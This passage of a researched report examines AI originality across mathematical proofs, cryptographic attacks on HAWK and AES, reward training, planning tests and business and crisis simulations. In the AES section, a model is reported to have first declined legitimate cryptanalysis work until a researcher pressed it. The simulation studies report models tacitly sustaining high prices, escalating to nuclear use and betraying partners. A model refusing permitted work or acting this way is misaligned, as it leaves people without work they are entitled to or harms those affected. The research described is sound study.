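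If a quantum computer reads its input T times before answering, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. The conjecture is that unless the polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial and repeat. The polynomial soon becomes nearly constant, and its value is then roughly the probability that the quantum computer answers yes.

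PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates influence with a polynomial in four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The first two bits have an influence of 0.02 each, and the third has 0.01. Reading the fourth bit alone removes about 86 per cent of the variance. The proof guarantees that even a polynomial with millions of bits has one with an influence of at least roughly 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. This is far from obvious, and it is enough to rule out an exponential advantage.

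The proof combines and extends known techniques. PSI credits ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang, by David Reimer, and others. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August read the full proof and wrote that it "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings them together "in a rather magical way". The proof also passed a check in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

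People posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, showed why it mattered, chose it as the target and built the research system. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and later improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much the research system contributed beyond the model itself. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. That seems a fair measure of the achievement, since specialists had centred whole research programmes on the problem and most already believed the conjecture.

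### A symmetry in HAWK and a message about AES

HAWK is a method for signing electronic documents, meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most advanced model, found a much faster attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

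HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. An automorphism is a movement that maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism could attack the scheme, but had not settled whether one could be found efficiently for HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought.

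The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics". It extends well-known tools, and he attributes its success to applying them more thoroughly than anyone had before. In Boden's terms, this is combining or exploring. By Livingston's standard, it is still creative because the means were new, effective and independently devised.

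The person running the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two agents investigated the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to exploit it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked.

In Anthropic's second result, the researcher mainly contributed the belief that a better attack on the cipher AES could be found. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its standard 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate its strength. The model at first declined to look for a better attack, writing that AES was the most studied cipher in existence and that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are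 impossible and so don't try. In further messages, the researcher told it to aim for seven rounds, not to switch to another cipher and not to settle for easy findings. None of these messages contained cryptographic ideas.

After three more days, the model devised a new way to compare intermediate results. This method removed the need to try 256 possible values at one stage of the best existing attack, and made that attack 200 to 800 times faster. Green considers this a modest advance. The attack would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, which is too many for anyone to run, so the speedup is theoretical. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

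The AES episode supports part of Felin and Holweg's account. The model's first answer repeated the prevailing opinion, and a person had to supply the contrary belief. But the person offered no theory of how to break the cipher. The model worked out the hypotheses and designed the experiments, which Felin and Holweg had thought a model could not do. If a few sentences of encouragement can supply the contrary belief, lacking one does little to stop a model from finding original solutions.

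### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It determines how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers.

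*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first and hardest is an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, which holds throughout some very long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the function to exclude zeros to the left.

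Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen work in a simplified setting, and this set the direction. The approach comes from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related hypothesis for mathematical objects called function fields. Stepanov's argument counts zeros with multiplicity, so one zero can count several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to x, the chain should be about √x links long. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of such contributions and was far ahead of him near the end. He published the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it.

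Nobody has counted the failed attempts behind this proof. For an earlier, smaller result about the same zeros, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. That result raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The number theorist James Maynard said at the time that none of Claude's approaches offered a path to the full hypothesis.

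Experts had expected the full proof to need new concepts. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he said the problem was beyond current AI. Mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, so it probably relies on a new connection between areas.

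Zador, who is not a mathematician, compared five formal proofs with an automatic analysis. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 of the 35 fields of mathematics he used, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. The program sorted the steps only by the names of files and results, and a proof this long would probably touch many fields anyway. But the finding agrees with what experts found in a related proof they had time to study.

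In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, along with more than 370 other results. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It introduced no new concepts and relied partly on techniques that Dunn had helped develop.

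### Combination, invention and consensus

A model's knowledge of every field is an advantage when the missing step is a connection between two of them. Few people know both lattice theory and the latest tools for attacking digital signatures, and almost nobody knows twelve fields of mathematics well. Training on existing text helps because it covers the techniques from both fields, even though no text connects them.

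One result may go beyond combining known ideas. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve many optimisation problems even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, texted her husband that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". This was her first impression on the night of the release, when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

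Models have also reached conclusions that contradicted expert opinion. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The school method gives ω = 3, and Strassen reduced it to about 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω was 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is exactly 9/4. In another case, AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Quanta Magazine suggests the paper was one reason people hadn't found it.

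These results contradict the earlier claim that language models cannot make scientific breakthroughs. *Mean Articulation Machines* placed ideas that conflict with accepted facts at the far end of its scale, and models have now proved results that leading experts thought were false or decades away. A model can reach a result that very few people expected by taking many individually plausible steps, with a checker to catch the mistakes.

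Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that people posed these problems precisely, often with years of work on why they mattered, and that no model had to decide which questions researchers should ask. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which was also a surprise within fixed rules. The successes also don't show how often models fail. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, since the company had surely tried it.

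### Whether rewards create abilities or reveal them

Researchers also disagree about what reward training contributes. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that rewarding a model for correct answers mostly makes it more likely to give solutions its base model could already produce. If they are right, such training makes a model more reliable without extending what it can solve.

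Their evidence relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a base model solves 40 of 100 problems half the time, another 40 problems 2 per cent of the time and the rest never. Reward training raises its success to 90 per cent on 65 problems but lowers it almost to zero on the others. With one attempt, the base model solves about 21 per cent of the problems and the trained model about 59 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solves 80 per cent and the trained model about 65 per cent.

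Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did much better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when both had many attempts. Lucky guesses at final answers could explain some of this, so they also read samples of the reasoning on hard problems, and found that base models reached some answers by valid steps. In contrast, training a model to imitate solutions from a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve.

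Karouzos and colleagues found a similar result in their Olmo 3 study. The base model solved 56 per cent of school mathematics problems at the first attempt and the finished Think model solved 93 per cent, but within 16 attempts all the models solved 94 to 97 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to reliability. They are probably right about this test, but it is too easy to settle whether training adds a new ability. If every problem had been equally hard for the base model, it would have failed all 16 attempts on only about two problems in a million. The few per cent it missed must be faulty questions or problems it had almost no chance of solving, and only the latter could help answer that question.

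Researchers at NVIDIA replied in May 2025 with ProRL, a much longer training run in which a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model consistently solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The model improved most where it had been weakest before the training. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems, as Yue and colleagues had found.

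Another experiment from 2025, by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, suggests that models can gain a new ability by learning to combine skills they already have. The researchers taught a model some invented functions that altered strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in succession. The model could then handle longer chains of functions than any it had practised. Training a model to imitate correct examples of the same tasks did not have this effect.

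Both sides could be right about a long solution. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model will complete the proof more than a third of the time. The base model could already take every step, but training has made it practical to find the whole proof within a few attempts. This effect would not show up on contest problems with short solutions, because the base model can catch up given a few hundred attempts.

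Reward training can also destroy abilities, for example by leaving a model with only one method per problem, but this can be avoided. Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy called Mesh Learning in October 2026. For each training problem, another model writes short descriptions of several methods, without any calculations. The model being trained makes a separate group of attempts with each description, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one method from becoming too dominant. After training, the model proposes its own method before attempting a problem. Its accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than that of strong alternatives. However, these were small models, and nobody outside the companies can run the equivalent comparison on the systems that made the mathematical discoveries, because their base versions are not public.

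### Plans that a program can check

A program can check a plan when the actions and their effects are fully specified. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks with a hand that can hold one block at a time. The program follows the proposed moves and reports the first illegal one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues used such tests to argue that language models could not plan. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of their Blocksworld problems. It solved almost none of the same problems when they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, which suggested that it was relying on familiar text.

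Kambhampati proposed that models could still help with planning by suggesting plans for an outside checker to test, with the checker's objections going back into the prompt. With up to 15 rounds of this, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. He also argued that the checker had to be separate, because models were poor at criticising their own plans.

Later models scored higher. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones, but it failed at most problems with many more blocks. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested models on new and harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program that searches systematically. Disguising the names still reduced the models' scores, but less than it had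 with earlier models.

These tests measure whether a plan is valid, not whether it is unusual. They are still relevant to originality because an unusual plan fails if its steps don't fit together. A model that loses track of which block is on top would probably also fail to plan a bookshop's cash flow. Models have become much better at keeping long sequences of steps consistent.

Kambhampati's practical advice, to have a separate checker verify what a model proposes, has held up better than his test results. In the mathematical and cryptographic discoveries, Lean or a working attack confirmed what the models proposed. But the proposer and checker are less separate than he suggested, since Mythos itself built much of the testing software for the HAWK attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* describes checking as the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that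 look real than results that are real. Even a Lean proof needs an expert to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Research ideas are a harder test, because checking one requires an experiment that can take months. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford compared ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from 49 researchers in language technology. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which were the AI's. On a ten-point scale, the experts gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.6 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8. They rated the AI's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference was too small to be reliable. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the AI generated on a topic were distinct.

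Reviewers can rate an idea as novel when it isn't, because they can't know every earlier paper. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that used the same methods as 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts found that 24 per cent of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Automatic plagiarism detectors missed most of these overlaps.

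In 2025, Si and two colleagues published a study in which researchers carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned ideas from their first study to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then judged the papers blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for people's ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and people's ideas scored higher on several measures. Reviewers could see weak results and missing comparisons in the finished papers that the proposals could not show. The larger fall for the AI's ideas was clear, but with only 43 projects, the final difference between the groups is uncertain.

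A program can test ideas automatically when the experiments are quick enough. In January 2026, Si and another group of colleagues reported a system in which models proposed ways to speed up the training of a small language model, and a program wrote the code, ran it and returned the result. Within ten rounds of generating ideas and keeping the best, the training time needed to reach a set level of performance fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7.

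Training the model that proposed the ideas, with the experimental results as rewards, improved its average idea but not its best ideas, because it converged on a few simple changes that reliably worked. Keeping a varied set of candidates therefore produced better research than this training did.

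## What models do when asked for strategy

Language models asked to make strategic choices tend to favour the same fashionable or established option, and the details of the case often make little difference. But most of this evidence comes from choices between two options and from simplified games, and a constant preference isn't necessarily mistaken. Few studies have scored whole business plans for both quality and originality, and their results conflict.

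### Slow results and copied plans

In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Csaszar defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value. So the bookseller has to wait a year for her results, and she can't run the year again with another plan. If the shop closes, the cause may be her plan or something outside her control, such as the council digging up the street in December.

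Comparing shops would help only if the sample were large. If a better plan raised a shop's chance of surviving the year from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need almost 400 shops following each plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

A plan can also stop working because other people adopt it. Suppose the town's readers would spend £1,500 a month in total on lending subscriptions, and running a scheme costs a shop £400 a month. The first shop to try it makes a monthly profit of £1,100. If three rivals copy it and the four shops share the subscribers equally, each takes in £375 and loses £25. The sameness of models' answers matters less in mathematics than in business, because a proof stays valid however many people use it.

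### Seven choices, one kind of answer

In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* in the Harvard Business Review. They gave models seven common business dilemmas, such as whether a firm should make distinctive or standard products, whether it should use technology to support its workers or to replace them, and whether it should favor long-term or short-term goals.

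*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The models usually chose distinctive products, technology that supports workers, and the long term, although their choices should have varied from case to case if they were weighing the details of each. These preferences often persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended doing both.

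*AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, reports that describing the company in detail made only a modest difference. A trade newsletter, AI Marketing Insights' *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*, puts the average shift at about 11 per cent. If the bookseller describes her lease and her customers, the details of her plan may change a great deal, but the study gives her little reason to expect a different direction from the one others receive.

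Romasanta and colleagues attribute the bias to the training text, in which "augmentation", for example, sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. That is plausible, but they tested assistants that had already been trained on human ratings, so the raters' preferences could also have created or strengthened the bias.

The uniform choices may also exaggerate how strongly the models prefer distinctive products. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that when researchers told models to choose between options with set probabilities, the models consistently picked whichever option was slightly more probable. If models treat their own preferences the same way, a model with only a slight preference for distinctive products would still recommend them nearly every time.

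The study also does not show that the favoured choices were wrong. Suppose distinctive products are the better choice for 80 per cent of firms. An adviser who always recommends them would be right 80 per cent of the time, while one who studies every firm carefully but misjudges a quarter of them would be right only 75 per cent. Giving every firm the same advice is a fault if it ignores information that would have improved the decision. Researchers would need cases where the better choice was known to show that this had happened.

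Choosing between two options is also very different from making a plan. If two booksellers are both told to stand out, one could open a chess café and the other a workshop for repairing old atlases. If they follow the advice well, their shops become less alike. The headline of IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* overstates the evidence, since the researchers ran simulations and didn't follow real chief executives.

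### Keeping what is already there

Public policy offers a cleaner test, because researchers can describe the same trade-off as a new proposal or as an existing policy. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo did this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in October 2026. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against the pause when it is a new proposal, but advises keeping it when it is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it.

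ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and presented each version twice, once with the policy as new and once as existing, for a total of 4,800 prompts per chatbot. The chatbots supported the policy about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new, so the advice depended on what was already in place in at least 36 of every 100 pairs. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation, so asking another company's model would rarely have corrected the bias.

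Some caution about change is reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks and the fact that someone adopted it is weak evidence that it works. But the prompts mentioned no such drawbacks, and a difference of 36 points is a lot to attribute to them. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias, and the researchers call their finding about electric cars tentative. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the models recommended electric cars more often to people in Norway, where such cars sell very well, than to people in Canada. In both countries, the models recommended them less often than people were already buying them.

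PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes another study, in which models facing moral dilemmas were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people. The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

Open-ended questions have produced similar results. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes an earlier study of four chatbots' answers about nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures. Their answers put most of the responsibility on governments and included little about businesses and investors.

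In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up the social budgets of Spain and Germany. All four tilted their budgets toward housing and youth unemployment and away from pensions and routine healthcare, which the paper attributes to the far greater attention the first two get in public debate. They did this for both countries, although a budget that suits one may not suit the other. The paper traces the tilt to the training text because all four models shared it, but the companies also use similar post-training methods, so the agreement doesn't show which of the two caused it.

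### Simulated crises

Military planners have long used wargames to study decisions they can't safely try out. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The experts formed 48 teams and advised a US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Over two moves, they could choose from 21 actions, with no single correct answer. A single copy of a model simulated a whole team's discussion and then its decision.

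GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. The models also differed from one another, with GPT-3.5 the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels.

The study also shows that personas don't always produce variety. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices didn't differ significantly. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Personas worked far better in Deng and colleagues' study of fitness products. The tasks may explain the difference, because a retired politician's experience can suggest new products, while the advisers had to choose from a fixed list of actions. The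 models that played the advisers are also old, and later ones may play their roles better.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer game in which newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led opposing states in a nuclear crisis. In each turn, a model reflected on the situation, forecast what its opponent would do and then acted. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. Payne found that the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none of them, though built by three different companies, ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw.

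Panda and Reddie suggest that the models learned this from strategists. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This is one of the more convincing accounts of how training text could narrow a model's strategies, but Panda and Reddie offer it as a plausible, untested explanation. They also mention Payne's hypothesis that training on human preferences is responsible instead.

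Results from other simulations don't easily fit the explanation that the literature on deterrence determines what models do. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models playing geopolitical games rarely justified their actions in openly adversarial terms, and ChatGPT and Qwen leaned towards cooperation. The models' choices overlapped most with people's in the first round.

Small changes in the prompt can also change a model's strategy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. In another study it cites, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 82 models faced two logically equivalent versions of a choice between individual and group interests.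 The models picked the second option 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other.

Models are very sensitive to wording here, although rewording often made no difference in the trendslop study. This is probably because a rewording changes the answer only if it changes the associations the question evokes. Those associations remain if the prompt still contrasts "augmentation" with "automation", but stressing personal risk instead of the common good replaces them.

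### Playing against people

Games with a clear winner show whether being predictable hurts a player. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides a fixed budget among several contests, and whoever allots more to a contest wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two candidates each spread 100 campaign trips over nine states, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every division loses to some other division, so a good player has to anticipate what opponents will do.

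The researchers held three tournaments in which every entry played every other. More than 200 people took part in the first. Popular models added one entry each for the second, and the third had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 models. People took the top ten places in both the second and third tournaments. In the third, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and models won 4.37.

One of the most successful entries divided the trips as 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13. It commits few trips to four states and wins the other five against anyone who spreads the trips evenly. The models often chose near-even divisions, which made up 27 per cent of their entries in the third tournament, compared with 7 per cent of people's. Of the numbers the models chose, 43 per cent ended in a 1, probably because an even split gives each state about 11 trips. Among people, the figure was 18.5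 per cent.

Scores varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 averaged between 277 and 294 points out of a possible 413. People averaged about 235, judging by the published scores, so these three models did better than the average person, although none of their entries reached the top ten. The models' overall average was low partly because some of them were very small. The entries also date from autumn 2025, and the models had no practice round to learn from. People didn't adapt much to their opponents either. They did well because their usual way of dividing the trips happened to suit the game.

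When a rival tries to guess a player's choice, the best strategy can be to choose at random. Suppose the bookseller can hold her annual sale in November and earn £3,000, or in October and earn £2,000. A chain across the road wants to hold its own sale in the same month, and if it succeeds, she earns nothing. If she always chooses November, the chain will soon learn to match her. If she chooses November 40 per cent of the time and October 60 per cent, she averages £1,200 whichever month the chain picks.

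*Failure to Mix* suggests that models would handle this badly. In a similar problem, a model chose to launch a luxury product because it reasoned that an aggressive competitor would expect the affordable one, which had the highest payoff. The reasoning is sensible, but a competitor who asked the same model could reproduce it and anticipate the luxury product. The bookseller would do better to ask the model for the right odds and roll a ten-sided die.

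### Different models and different users

In some strategic settings, models behave differently from one another. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), inexpensive models from four companies set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds, without communicating. The firms can earn more if they all keep prices high, but each has an incentive to undercut the others. Lee measured profits on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, the profit if the four firms acted as a single monopoly.

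When all four firms used the same model, Claude reached 79 per cent, Gemini 72 and DeepSeek 24. GPT made no extra profit because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and it lost customers. In markets that mixed the models, Gemini opened with the highest price, and Claude and DeepSeek settled on prices a few cents lower and earned more. The models had the same instructions, so the differences came from the models.

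*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across several games, models from different companies played alike when the game was purely competitive but differed in how much they cooperated. An upgrade could reverse a model's behaviour, as when GPT-5 Mini betrayed its partner 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini had. Choosing another model can therefore change a strategy, but these experiments measured only a price or a decision to cooperate, so they don't show that any of the models would propose an original plan.

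Burtch found that people who work with models can also keep their own strategies varied. He analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers often use 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9 per cent in May 2026.

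The evidence that approaches stayed varied while the wording converged is good but not conclusive. The margin of error on one measure, the average distance between programs, is wide enough that approaches could have been converging as fast as wording. A second measure, which estimates how many independent directions the programs span, rules that out. However, approaches were slightly closer together in contests with more AI-written code. Unlike planners, Kaggle users also have a public leaderboard that quickly shows whether an unusual approach works and rewards those who find one that does.

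### Whole plans

Studies that score complete proposals are closer to what the bookseller wants, and models do better in them. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition for new companies, and concluded that the models of the time could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

Results on originality are mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues describe a study by Léonard Boussioux and co-authors that compared proposals from people with proposals from human-guided models in a contest for businesses that reuse or recycle materials. Judges rated the models' proposals higher for strategic viability but lower for novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues also describe a blind evaluation of ideas for sustainable packaging, in which ChatGPT scored higher than human professionals on both novelty and benefit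 to customers. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), raters considered models' ideas more original, more useful and more worthy of investment than people's, but less feasible.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing models with different groups of people, since an idea that seems new next to a student's may seem ordinary next to an expert's. The raters also judged the proposals only as written. When researchers carried out research ideas from models and from people, the models' early lead disappeared, and the same could happen with business proposals. Feasibility ratings are the most likely to change once someone has to find the money and staff.

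Models seem weaker at the parts of strategy that depend on what other people do. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which leading models produced coherent business strategies but had trouble adapting to change, responding to competitors and finding a distinctive position in the market. A plan can therefore read well and still be the same as everyone else's.

Timing may matter when people and models plan together. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, some of whom had a model's help in defining the problem as well as in finding and judging solutions. Help from a model led students to consider more alternatives but, as the title indicates, with less strategic focus.

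Models may be better at choosing among proposals than many people expect. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models and people ranked new ventures before anyone knew how they would do. Each ranking was scored by its correlation with the actual results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best of three investors with MBA training scored 0.45, and another scored 0.04. The combined ranking of an online crowd scored 0.19.

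This result is strong because the outcomes did not yet exist, so they could not have been in the training text. But the test was small: a correlation had to exceed about 0.31 to be distinguishable from chance, which implies only about thirty ventures. Ranking a mixed group of ventures is also easier than ranking sixteen plans for the same shop, particularly if a model wrote them all and they resemble one another.

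### The value of variety

Suppose the bookseller has sixteen plans that look equally good, and their true merits follow a normal distribution. If the plans are varied enough that their merits are independent, the best of the sixteen will on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than a plan picked at random.

Now suppose the plans resemble one another, so that their merits have a correlation of ρ. The merit of each plan then has a part that all the plans share, C, and a part of its own, U:

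merit = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × U

All the plans share C, so choosing among them can't improve it. If every plan depends on customers wanting a café, and customers don't want one, all sixteen fail. The plans differ only in the second part, so the expected advantage of the best one shrinks to 1.77 × √(1 − ρ), which is 0.79 when the correlation is 0.8. The best of three independent plans has an expected advantage of 0.85, so choosing from three independent plans is slightly better than choosing from sixteen similar ones. She would need roughly 15,000 similar plans to match sixteen independent ones.

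These figures assume that she can recognise the best plan. If her assessments have a correlation of r with the true merits of plans in general, and her errors are as large for similar plans as for different ones, the expected advantage of the plan she picks out of sixteen is

1.77 × (1 − ρ) / √(1/r² − ρ)

The table uses the venture tournament's figures of 0.74 for the best model and 0.45 for the best investor as a rough guide to how well a judge might do.

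| Judge's correlation with true merit | 16 independent plans | 16 plans correlated at 0.8 | 3 independent plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 1.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Similarity among plans does more harm when the judge makes mistakes. Similar plans differ only slightly in merit, so a judge's errors easily outweigh the differences. A judge as good as the best investor gains almost nothing by choosing among sixteen similar plans. With sixteen independent plans, the same judge does as well as a perfect judge choosing among sixteen similar ones.

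Variety can also lower the average merit, since the more unusual ideas in a set are often worse. By the table's figures, a judge at 0.45 should still prefer the independent plans unless their average is more than 0.62 standard deviations lower. For a perfect judge, the limit is 0.98.

Nobody has measured whether real plans have a correlation of 0.8. It can't be estimated from embedding similarity, because two plans can read alike and have very different results. A lending scheme at £5 a month might fill the shop while the same scheme at £15 fails. Plans that read differently may also share a hidden assumption, such as that people in the town still want to read printed books.

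### Advice for planners

Based on the calculation, it seems better to ask for fewer plans, each depending on different things. The bookseller could request one plan that works even if no new customers come, one that works if her rent doubles and one that doesn't rely on selling books. The general method is to start from varied points and then revise the results to make them more different. It worked well when researchers tested it on product ideas, but they have not tested it on whole strategies, and the failure of personas in the 2024 wargame gives some reason to doubt it would work there.

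A user should probably write down what they think the problem is before asking a model for plans. If the model defines the problem, its definition rules out some solutions, and every user who relies on the model for this may start from the same definition. The trial with MBA students comes closest to testing this advice.

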